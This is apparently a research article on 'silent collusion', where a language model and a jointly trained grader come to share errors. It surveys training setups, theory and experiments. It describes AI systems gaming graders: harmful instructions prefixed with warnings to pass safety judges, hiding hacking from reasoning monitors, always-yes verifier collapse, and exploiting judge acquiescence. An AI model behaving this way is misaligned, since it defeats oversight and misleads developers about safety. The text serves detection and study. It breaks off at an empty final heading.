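# Detecting silent collusion between a model and a grader that are trained together

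## How joint training works and what silent collusion means

A large language model is a program that writes text, and it acquires most of its ability by learning to predict the next word in a vast body of writing. Developers then adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, the score can come from an answer key or a test program. Most requests have no answer key, so someone or something must judge, for example, whether advice is sound or a reply to a dangerous request is safe. Developers commonly leave that judgement to a second model.

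The policy is the model being trained, and the grader is the model that scores it. Graders include reward models (networks that output a number predicting how much people would like an answer), verifiers, discriminators and language models acting as judges. In joint training, which many recent systems use, the grader also changes during the run or is the same network as the policy. This creates a risk of silent collusion, in which the policy and grader come to share errors, so that scores rise while the answers become no better or safer.

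### One training step

The policy receives a prompt and writes several answers, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm compares every score with the average for the group. It then alters the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. A widely used algorithm of this kind is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which computes for each answer an "advantage":

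A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer in the group receives the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version for checkable tasks, in which a deterministic function gives a positive reward for a correct answer and no reward otherwise. Replacing that function with a grader leaves the step unchanged, except that the score can now be wrong.

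Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the usual training objective. The policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r(x, y) is the grader's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference version of itself, and β sets the price of moving. The true quality of the answer appears nowhere in the expression. It influences training only to the extent that the grader's score tracks it.

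Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests for help breaking into someone's email account. The grader has learned from examples in which safe replies often contain a warning. The model then writes a warning that breaking in is illegal, followed by full instructions. If the grader passes this answer, the next update makes similar answers more likely.

Real judges have had this weakness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took answers to safety-related prompts and made a copy of each that differed only in opening with a refusal-style apology. They then asked 11 language models which version was safer, and the right verdict was a tie. Nine preferred the apologetic version, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points; one showed almost no preference, and one leaned towards the original. When the judges compared answers from two different models, which is closer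 to ordinary use, the apology changed win rates by at most 15 points. All the judges are older models, so these effect sizes are weak evidence about today's graders. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is more likely to still apply. They suggest that apologies correlate with safety in the data because models usually apologise when they refuse.

### Four arrangements of policy and grader

In the simplest arrangement, developers collect human preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model on them, then freeze it and use it as the grader while training the policy. If this grader approves harmful answers that include a warning, the policy may learn to exploit this, but the set of harmful answers the grader would approve doesn't change.

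Other developers keep two separate models and update them in turn. In *EvoLM* (2026), the second model writes rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging an answer. The policy trains for K steps while the rubric writer stays fixed, and then the rubric writer trains for K steps on pairs of answers built from the policy's latest outputs. The judge that applies the rubrics stays frozen, as Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, but its criteria keep changing. *ARCO* (2026) shortens the cycle to a single batch of outputs, from which both models learn. For the first few epochs, its policy trains only on the final outcome of each task, which gives the evaluator time to improve before its scores are used to train the policy. Retraining can also be slow. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions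 of a Meta chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with reward models retrained on fresh human preferences along the way.

One network can also fill both roles. *Sci-CoE* (2026) mixes problem-solving and verification examples in the same training batch, so each update changes the solver and the verifier together. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that with a separate verifier, the average score can rise only if the policy produces more of what the verifier already rates highly. With shared parameters, the score can also rise because the verifier gives higher scores to answers the policy was already writing. Nothing in the objective favours better answers over this more lenient grading, and in the extreme case the verifier accepts almost every answer ("always-yes collapse").

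Adversarial training rewards the grader for detecting the policy's failures. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic labels each answer as written by a human expert or by the policy. The critic earns 1 for a correct label, and the policy earns 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert". In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names the criterion that an answer is most likely to fail, and the policy is trained to write answers that fail none. Such a critic gains nothing by approving a harmful answer that opens with a warning, provided that whatever determines the rewards can detect the harm. A label that records only who wrote the answer does not guarantee this, since the critic may identify the author by style alone.

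### Why developers update the grader

A fixed grader learns from answers written before the training run, and the run then changes the answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that can only approximate human judgement fits best on answers like those in its training data. Once the policy's answers have changed, the best fit to the old answers is no longer the best fit to the new ones, and even unlimited data of the old kind is not guaranteed to produce the best policy. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), prompts from outside the reward model's training data often made the run unstable or caused it to collapse, so the developers removed them.

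Nie and colleagues measured how often their reward models agreed with human annotators in a production system. The September 2024 model agreed on 72.5 per cent of comparisons in its newest training batch, but on only 56 to 58 per cent in the next three batches, where chance would give 50. Each retrained successor returned to between 72 and 74 per cent on its own newest batch. Users and topics presumably also changed over those months, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole decline.

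A second reason for joint training is that a judge cannot train the policy to write better answers than it does now if the judge cannot recognise them. *J-Zero* (2026) updates its judge to raise this limit, and requires that the labels used to train the judge not depend on the judge's own signals.

An experiment with image generators indicates why that condition matters. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained a model that both draws images and scores them. When they froze the scoring part, its rank correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy drifted. They then refreshed the scorer five times on current images that it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly after each refresh, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19, whereas Meta's reward models recovered with new labels from people.

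Wang and colleagues write that updating the grader deals with the drift, but they warn that the loop can collapse into "shared shortcuts" if the grader and policy adapt too closely to each other without external grounding. Their survey's reasoning is stronger than its evidence. In a case it presents as among the clearest, a policy learned to hide its hacking from a monitor of its written reasoning, which can happen even if only the policy adapts. An experiment has to measure the grader separately to show that it changes too.

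### What counts as silent collusion

Silent collusion occurs when a policy and a grader converge on the same errors during joint training, so that scores rise without real improvement. It requires neither intent nor communication. In the email example, the grader passes a few harmful answers because they carry warnings. The developer then trains the grader on recent outputs labeled with the grader's own verdicts, so those answers become training examples of safe answers. The grader treats warnings as stronger evidence of safety, and the policy adds them more often. After enough rounds, the grader passes any harmful answer that carries a warning.

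The two models may share errors from the start. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the same provider or family.

Reward hacking of a fixed grader looks very similar to silent collusion from the outside. The policy earns high scores in a way the designers did not intend, but the grader doesn't change. Chen and Pan separated the two by running the same training with the scorer either frozen or sharing weights with the policy. In both versions, the model's score for its own images rose while the outside panel's fell. On GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, the frozen version lost 7.6 points and the shared version lost 9.4, so most of the harm occurred even without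 a change in the grader. Chen and Pan also rescored a fixed set of good and bad image pairs at every checkpoint, and this distinguished the two versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the frozen scorer's ability to rank the good image higher stayed at 0.812, while the shared scorer's fell to 0.630. Their training blocked any direct incentive to corrupt the shared scorer, which degraded as a side effect of updates meant for the generator.

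Deliberate coordination is a separate problem. *Colosseum* (2026) looks for collusion among cooperating AI agents by having a language model read their transcripts. This is sensible when agents exchange messages, but a policy and a grader that drift together may leave nothing to read. *PROVE* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which agents in a long game learn from feedback to accept each other's work without evidence. If the work is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting without evidence earns more whenever p exceeds one half. The paper concludes that such collusion is "not a malfunction of the model". However, these agents learn through private written reflections, which an investigator can inspect.

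Joint training can also improve both models, which is the result developers hope for. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trained a reasoning model together with a discriminator that earns reward for detecting faulty steps. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with an answer key, rose by 7.3 points for one model and 10.0 for another. A change in the grader is therefore not evidence of collusion. EvoLM's rubrics, for example, changed from vague demands for accuracy to specific facts that a judge could check. Shan and Shao also treat an evolving evaluator as a normal feature of adaptive systems, and use "collapse" to mean that the evaluator can no longer tell good from bad.

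### Counting accepts and rejects

The difference shows up in four counts. The grader can pass a good output (a true accept) or a bad one (a false accept), and it can reject a bad output (a true reject) or a good one (a false reject). The invented figures below describe 1,000 answers to risky requests at two points in a run like the email one, with careful expert review deciding which answers are safe.

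| Checkpoint and verdict | Safe answers | Harmful answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, grader passes | 540 (true accepts) | 40 (false accepts) | 580 |
| Early, grader rejects | 60 (false rejects) | 360 (true rejects) | 420 |
| Late, grader passes | 570 (true accepts) | 380 (false accepts) | 950 |
| Late, grader rejects | 30 (false rejects) | 20 (true rejects) | 50 |

The training loop has access only to the last column, where the pass rate rises from 58 to 95 per cent. The policy gives 400 bad answers in 1,000 at both checkpoints, so it is no less harmful. The false-accept rate, the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, rises from 10 to 95 per cent. The score-truth gap, the grader's average score minus the measured rate of good outputs, rises from −2 to +35 percentage points.

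These counts don't show whether the grader changed. A fixed grader that had always passed answers with warnings would produce the same figures late in training, once the policy had learned to add warnings everywhere. Researchers can tell whether the grader has changed by rescoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of labelled outputs, at each checkpoint, as Chen and Pan did.

Few papers report how many failures a grader accepts when it learns during the run. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does so for a simulated robot arm whose success classifier retrained on the robot's own episodes. In one generation the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, a false-accept rate of 33 per cent. The count was possible because the simulator records whether the task succeeded.

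### Inside and outside the loop

Every test for silent collusion compares something inside the training loop (the grader's scores, its stated confidence or any labels it produces) with something outside it (answer keys, human reviewers, or judges whose scores never train either model). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends making this comparison routinely, arguing that success under the reward model that trained the policy is not enough.

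Joint training can turn out well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged 25,600 answers per run and checked them against an answer key that was not used to compute the reward. The gap between reward and truth stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps. Joint training can also fail, as it did with version 12 of Meta's chat model. The reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version's answers higher 70.7 per cent of the time, but a live trial found that depth of engagement had fallen by 2.9 per cent. Engagement is a poor measure of quality or safety, but it was the developers' target, and the reward model no longer predicted it accurately.

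An outside judge helps only if it makes different errors from the grader. *Llama 2* (2023) compared Meta's model with ChatGPT and found a larger advantage for Meta's model when the judge was Meta's own reward model, which its developers suspected of bias, than when the judge was GPT-4. But a second language model may well make the same errors as the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, because they tended to err on the same items. For example, if a grader mistakes the presence of warnings for safety, a judge from another company that makes the same mistake would confirm the grader's verdict.

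A gap between scores inside the training loop and outside it can also appear when the grader is accurate. Huang and colleagues split the gap into judge error, where the grader misjudges the outputs it sees, and a transfer gap, where a real gain fails to carry over to new conditions. In their driving experiments, 15 policies improved on the loop's own scenes but got worse in an unfamiliar city, and even a perfectly accurate grader inside the loop would have kept 8 of them. Isolating the grader's error therefore requires an outside measure that scores the same outputs as the grader.

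## Theory: why shared errors can be a stable result of training

The counts of accepts and rejects reduce to one equation. Let a be the policy's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are good. Let p be the true-accept rate, the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and let f be the false-accept rate. Good outputs that pass make up a·p of the total, and bad outputs that pass make up (1 − a)·f. If a pass scores 1 and a rejection scores 0, the average score is

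S = a·p + (1 − a)·f

Suppose that early in a run 70 per cent of the policy's outputs are good, and the grader passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The score, which is the share of outputs that pass, is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69. Later, only 55 per cent of outputs are good, but the grader passes 98 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones. The score is now 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.94. With the original grader, the policy's decline would have lowered the score to 0.59.

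### Recovering accuracy from the score

We cannot infer the accuracy from the score alone, because many combinations of a, p and f produce the same S. Even when the score is close to the true accuracy, the grader may be unreliable. In the early example, the two differ by only one point because the 6 outputs in every 100 that the grader wrongly passes nearly cancel out the 7 it wrongly rejects.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the equation to recover accuracy:

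a = (S − f) / (p − f)

They estimate p and f from a sample of outputs that people have labelled. This works well when the two rates are far apart, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when they are close. Overestimating f by two points changes the estimated accuracy from 70 to 69 per cent in the early example and from 55 to 40 per cent in the late one.

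The labels also go out of date when the grader changes. Combining the early values of p and f with the late score gives an accuracy of 106 per cent. A developer would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller change in the grader would give a wrong answer that is believable.

At the extreme, a grader that passes everything gives every policy a score of 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a judge used on AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, such a result puts no limit on the true defect rate.

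### When a lenient grader still teaches

A grader can make many mistakes and still improve the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training with GRPO as a competition between kinds of answer, in which those with above-average scores become more common. If b is the share of bad answers, their simplest equation is

rate of change of b = −η × (p − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Bad answers die out if p is greater than f, and they take over if f is greater than p. If the two are equal, the policy drifts without direction. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the scores of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy began to fall at the predicted point.

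In the late example above, p exceeds f by 0.08, so the equation predicts that the policy would still improve, at about a third of its early speed. Leniency alone therefore does not make errors permanent. But real training may stall sooner because GRPO compares answers in small groups. If each of eight answers has a 94 per cent chance of passing, all eight pass about 60 per cent of the time, and a group with equal scores gives no training signal. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that scores may be equal because the grader cannot tell the answers apart or because the answers really are alike.

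The equation also treats all bad answers as equally likely to pass, which hides the effect of a blind spot. In the earlier example of a model that learns to put warnings on harmful answers, suppose the grader passes 90 per cent of safe answers, 5 per cent of harmful answers without a warning and 95 per cent of harmful answers with one. At first, 70 per cent of answers are safe, 28 per cent are harmful without a warning and 2 per cent are harmful with one. The overall false-accept rate, f, is 11 per cent, far below the true-accept rate, p, so the grader looks sound. But harmful answers with warnings have the highest pass rate, so they spread fastest. As they replace the other harmful answers, f rises towards 95 per cent and overtakes p, although the grader has not changed.

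The usual training objective can prevent this because it penalizes the policy for moving away from its reference version, and that penalty may outweigh the extra five points. It also cannot happen if the policy never writes a harmful answer with a warning, because training then has nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues similarly note that their model cannot create correct answers where none exist.

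### Why the errors can persist

Joint training has reached a fixed point when updates no longer change the policy or the grader. Suppose the grader passes everything the policy writes, and its developer retrains it on its own verdicts. The policy's outputs all receive the same score, and the grader's training labels all match its verdicts, so neither receives a training signal to change. A network that grades itself can reach this state by collapsing into always answering yes.

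Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove a related result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In each round of their model, the reward model and its internal representation of answers are refitted, and then the policy is updated by multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The probabilities stay constant only if all these factors are equal, so the system can stop changing only when every answer the policy still gives earns the same reward.

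That stable point can be good, since a policy that writes only excellent answers would also earn equal rewards for all of them, and Dong and colleagues assume that the reward model learns from human preferences throughout. The theorem does not apply directly to the usual objective, because their policy is not penalized for moving away from a fixed reference version. It does show that a settled system offers no evidence of quality, because its scores no longer distinguish between answers.

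Labels from outside the training loop can disrupt a stable state in which the model and grader share errors. If people label even a few accepted outputs as bad, a grader that passes everything makes measurable errors, which training can correct.

### The incentive to accept

Yet a grader that learns from true labels may still have little reason to check. In *PROVE*, for example, a limit on messages prevents the reviewer from receiving the work log it needs, and the rules then require it to reject the work. But the reviewer earns more by accepting without evidence when more than half of the work is correct. The agents solved about 87 per cent of their tasks, so the feedback usually marked a reviewer wrong for following the rule.

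Partial evidence weakens this incentive but does not remove it. At 87 per cent accuracy, the odds that a piece of work is good are about 6.7 to 1, so a suspicious feature justifies rejection only if it is more than about 6.7 times as common in bad work as in good work. Developers could train the grader on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, but they would need to know which outputs are bad.

Penalising the acceptance of bad work is another possible remedy, but the penalty has to grow as the policy improves. *PROVE* considers a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. Rejecting without evidence pays better only if

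λ > (4a − 2) / (1 − a)

The threshold is about 11 when 87 per cent of the work is correct, 36 at 95 per cent and 196 at 99 per cent. A penalty that works early in training can therefore become too small later.

The paper's own solution is to reward agents according to the evidence they received. An agent loses a point for accepting without the log and loses nothing for rejecting without it, however often the work is correct. After training with this reward, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 to 1 per cent.

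The agents improved much less at recognising bad work. When they were free to send the log, they accepted incorrect work in about 7.5 per cent of verdicts, compared with about 9 per cent before training (both figures are derived from the paper's totals). The reward explains part of this, because it makes evidence a condition of acceptance without ensuring that the grader uses it. When an agent has the log, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that accepts everything without reading the log is right 87 per cent of the time and averages 0.74 points.

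### Which player commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines when training would lead a grader to check evidence properly. In its game, a prover, which represents the policy, sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and a verifier, which represents the grader, gives the verdict. The verifier earns reward for a correct verdict, while the prover earns reward for a "yes", whether or not that is the right answer.

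A good verifier is sound, meaning that no message can make it accept a false case, and complete, meaning that for every true case some message can persuade it. Anil and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither the prover nor the verifier can do better by changing its strategy under the rules of the game. The results depend on the order in which the prover chooses a strategy, the verifier chooses a strategy and the case becomes known. A player who chooses first takes the other's best response into account.

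| Order | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, case | Sound and complete checking |
| Verifier, case, prover | Sound and complete checking |
| Prover and verifier together, then case | Good checking is possible but not guaranteed |
| Prover, verifier, case | Prover sends uninformative messages |
| Case, then prover and verifier together | Trivial verifier |
| Case, verifier, prover | Trivial verifier |
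| Prover, case, verifier | Trivial verifier |
| Case, prover, verifier | Trivial verifier |

A "trivial verifier" appears whenever the verifier knows the case before choosing its strategy. It can then always answer "yes" for a true case or always answer "no" for a false one. Its verdict is correct, but it ignores the prover's message and so learns nothing about checking. A grader that has memorised the answers to its training questions would have the same weakness. Its training accuracy would be high, but developers could learn little from that about how it handles a new and misleading argument.

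When the prover commits first, honest messages hurt it because the verifier learns to reject every false case. The prover does better by always sending the same message, which leaves the verifier to guess. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone".

A verifier that commits first has to choose a rule that works even against the prover's best attempt to exploit it. If a perfect checking rule exists, the verifier can adopt it and make no errors. Any other rule can fail in some case, so only perfect checking is an equilibrium. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a version of this result for language models.

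Ordinary joint training does not give the grader this advantage. The grader is updated on the policy's current outputs, without accounting for how the policy will react, so the process is closer to the game in which both players choose at the same time. That game has good equilibria, but it also has one in which the verifier ignores the messages and the prover has no reason to make them useful, and neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

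Rewards matter as well as order. In a toy experiment, Anil and colleagues trained a verifier with a prover that shared its goal, then froze the verifier and optimised messages to deceive it. All of its acceptances were false. A verifier trained against an opposing prover made no false acceptances in the same test.

The theorem also needs a verifier capable of perfect checking. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give a four-case example without one. The verifier always accepts true cases if the prover is honest, and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8. This is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise the chance that one false case is accepted from 3/8 to 5/8 by changing its message. They add that low average error is a weak goal for safety, since a verifier can achieve it and still be easy to fool on particular cases.

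### Why repeated checks leave the same errors

Repeating a check can reduce even an error rate of five in eight. If the verifier makes a fresh random choice each time, a false case passes five checks in a row less than 10 per cent of the time. This calculation requires the errors to be independent, and they are not when the verifier has a blind spot.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a system that releases an answer only if it passes all k checks. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that survive is the average of αᵏ, whereas a calculation that assumes independence raises the average of α to the power k.

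Suppose 10 per cent of errors always pass and the other 90 per cent each pass a check with probability 0.2. A single check lets through 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 28 per cent of errors. Further checks have the following effect.

| Number of checks | Errors that survive | Prediction if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0.17% |

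After five checks, nearly all the surviving errors belong to the group that always passes. The calculation that assumes independent checks understates the failure rate by a factor of almost 60, and no number of further checks would bring the true rate below 10 per cent.

The same problem arises, less severely, even when no error always passes. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are correct, the average error has a 30 per cent chance of passing a check, and verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7 per cent of the released answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as there would be if the verdicts were independent.

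Extra checks can do harm if they sometimes reject correct answers. In another example, the share of released answers that are correct peaks at 79 per cent after five checks and falls to 62 per cent after twenty. By then the checks have removed many correct answers, while the errors that remain are the ones most likely to pass. Han recommends changing the kind of check, for instance by using a different family of models or another source of evidence.

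Han's model keeps the mixture of errors fixed, but training would change it. Errors that always pass earn the full reward each time, while the others earn it one time in five. The policy therefore learns to produce more of the errors that always pass, and their share could rise well above 10 per cent. Requiring five passes would speed this up, because the other errors would then almost never earn a reward.

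### How often training reaches these states

Theory can identify conditions under which shared errors would last, but not how often real training meets them. That depends on the values of a, p and f, on which errors the policy can produce and on how quickly the grader changes. Han tested the cascade model only on simulated data and knows of no study that has measured the correlation in a real pair of generator and verifier. The *PROVE* agents learned through written reflections rather than parameter updates, so they illustrate the incentive but not the effect of joint training. Results about equilibria are also of little use for predicting a run that stops before reaching one. A theorem about generative adversarial networks shows that a discriminator of limited size can miss a severe lack of variety in the generator's output, but it does not establish how often this happens.

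One experiment has tested part of the theory under realistic conditions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with real test suites that passed some incorrect programs. The suites still passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones, so the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts that wrong solutions will not spread. They did not spread in any of the three groups of runs. Their share fell in one group. It stayed roughly level in the other two, which is less improvement than the equation predicts in the long run.

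However, the averages hid the fact that close to half of the reward given to wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in particular tasks. The test suites also stayed fixed throughout, so the result is some reassurance about using an imperfect grader, but not about using one that learns alongside the policy.

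## Experiments on models that grade their own answers

The most direct way to train a grader alongside the policy is to use one network for both, but an update meant to improve the network's writing may then also change how it grades.

### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early example. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, then scored them itself using criteria given in a second prompt. The researchers used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answers more likely without needing a separate reward model. The updated model both wrote and judged the answers in the next round. After three rounds, it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro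 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

GPT-4-Turbo judges the AlpacaEval answers, as The Decoder pointed out, so this result came from a grader outside the training loop and not from the model's opinion of itself. But two language models can favour the same superficial features, such as length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, addressed a "length explosion", in which answers could grow from round to round because the judge tended to prefer long ones. It countered this by choosing the shorter answer whenever two scores were close.

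Unlike the original method, the follow-up also trained the model's judging directly. The same model took on a third role as "meta-judge", comparing its own judgements, and it learned from pairs of better and worse judgements as well as from pairs of answers. Its verdicts came to agree more closely with those of people and of GPT-4, which is outside evidence that a self-grading model can become a better grader. However, because one model fills all three roles, nothing inside the training loop would expose an error common to them all. A word count can reveal excessive length, but no similarly simple check reveals a factual mistake that the model believes.

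*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that these early methods did poorly in mathematics. Later experiments have often used mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, which lets researchers see whether the model's grades are correct.

### How a shared verifier becomes permissive

*Soft-SVeRL* reports the results of training one such model without safeguards. The model learns to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a particular word. Before training, a separate model turns each prompt into a checklist. The policy's own network then judges whether an answer passes each item, and answers that pass more items score higher. Simple programs can check the same kinds of instruction, so the researchers measured real success with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rule-based checks, and kept those checks out of the reward.

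A network that grades itself can raise its score by writing better answers or by grading more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* calls this "gradient coupling" because both changes improve the same objective through the same parameters.

The argument applies to the objective, but not necessarily to each update. A standard GRPO step calculates the scores first and then treats them as fixed numbers. It also subtracts the group average, so raising every answer's score by the same amount would not affect the update. The verifier can still change as a side effect of training the writer, as it did in Chen and Pan's image generator. If it becomes permissive, the score does not train it to become strict again.

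*Soft-SVeRL* also points to a problem that exists before any update. A network is likely to overrate the answers it generates most easily. A verifier may therefore perform well on a standard test set but badly on the current policy's outputs, which it has to score.

In the run without safeguards, the IFEval score of Cohere's Command R7B fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps while its measured reward improved. The paper describes this as consistent with always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost everything. This is an inference from the fall in accuracy, and a count of wrongly approved checklist items at each checkpoint would be more direct evidence.

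Two other runs help to identify the cause. When the starting model served as a fixed verifier, the policy scored 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, almost exactly where it had begun. The initial judge therefore neither helped nor harmed the policy when it could not change, although this run was only half as long. A fixed outside verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, raised the score to 84.2 per cent after 500 steps. On the starting model's answers, this verifier wrongly passed 28 per cent of the requirements that the answers failed to meet. But it also passed 87 per cent of the requirements that they did meet, and it did not become more lenient as the policy trained.

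### Keeping the verifier strict

*Soft-SVeRL* adds four safeguards. The network gives several verdicts on each checklist item, which reduces random error. It also trains on "gold" examples with known labels, so that its standard for a satisfied requirement does not come only from its own output. The third safeguard, replay, adds recent answers from the policy and labels them by vote. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75 per cent of the votes are yes and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5 per cent are. The method discards items in between. Finally, a penalty discourages yes votes on answers that did not pass the whole checklist.

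| Version, after 100 training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 73.89% |
| Gold labels, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Gold labels, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Replay added, three votes | 76.27% |
| Replay added, eight votes | 77.02% |

The strong penalty probably suppressed some correct approvals along with the wrong ones, which would explain why weakening it helped. The differences are small. The last step in the table is a difference of about four prompts out of 541, and the total gain of 3.1 points is less than a third of the gain from longer training with the fixed outside verifier.

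These runs also lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the run that collapsed, so they do not show whether the safeguards would hold for longer. Every version used gold labels, so the comparison cannot show whether the other safeguards would be enough without them.

The method's rules suggest that they would not. Suppose the network has a blind spot and votes yes eight times out of eight on every item for a bad answer. Replay then stores those wrong verdicts as correct labels. The penalty does not apply, because it covers only answers that have failed at least one item. Extra votes do not help, since they all agree. Only gold labels that covered that kind of mistake could contradict the verdict.

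### Collapse after apparent success

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that short runs can be misleading. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After each solution, they asked the same network, with its current parameters, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

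At first, accuracy rose from roughly 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and over six trials it stayed close to that of a comparison model rewarded using the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic, and it repeated the final answer many times or asserted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts suggest that such phrases exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

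This may be ordinary reward hacking, although it looks like silent collusion. In the shorter runs, an evaluator that changed with the policy gave much the same results as a frozen copy. Accuracy also began to decline under two frozen evaluators from other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. The policy may therefore have found a weakness that the evaluator had from the start. Rescoring an anchor set throughout the long run would show whether the evaluator had become more lenient as well.

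Rentschler and Roberts also tried adding judges, averaging the changing evaluator's score with those of three frozen models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed because the policy found formulas that most of the judges accepted.

In another version, the evaluator was given the true answer before judging solutions to some of the training prompts, which helped much more. Accuracy remained stable when this was done for 10 per cent of prompts and declined only slightly at 1 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts explain that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgements of correctness.

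The logarithmic form of the reward may also have contributed. A formula that raises the probability of "Yes" from 95 to 99 per cent gains only about 0.04, but if the evaluator can see the true answer and gives a wrong solution a probability of 1 per cent instead of 99, the loss is about 4.6. One such prompt could then outweigh about a hundred small gains elsewhere, provided that the policy also answers it correctly some of the time, since the update compares answers to the same prompt. A pass-or-fail reward has no such imbalance, so making 1 per cent of prompts of this kind might not be enough with that reward.

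### The wording of the judging prompt

Whether self-grading works at all can depend on what the judge is asked. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 19 as (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the model judged the solutions, and a program checked them independently.

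Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, ranging from simple to highly explicit. Early in training, under every prompt, the judge rejected almost all the wrong solutions it could be expected to reject. Later, the policy learned to get wrong solutions past the judge under the three less explicit prompts. The judge became substantially worse at rejecting errors, and the average self-reward moved away from the reward the program would have given. Under the most explicit prompt, the two rewards stayed close, and performance improved by about 20 per cent over the baseline, as it did when the program supplied the reward.

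All four prompts looked sound at first, so a judge's early false-accept rate is a poor guide to its later performance. The judge's parameters never changed, so this is reward hacking, not silent collusion. A detailed prompt is also easier to write for Countdown than for most uses of a language model, because the puzzle's rules fit in a few lines. No short list of conditions defines good medical advice or a safe reply.

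A policy can keep improving while its judge's error rate rises. Simonds and colleagues had a model judge its own solutions to simple integration problems, and it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of them. The false-accept rate rose gradually during training, but accuracy on test problems continued to improve. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct solutions in a format that the checking program could not read. The researchers also found that GPT-4o, a stronger judge, was much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

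### Rewarding the grade itself

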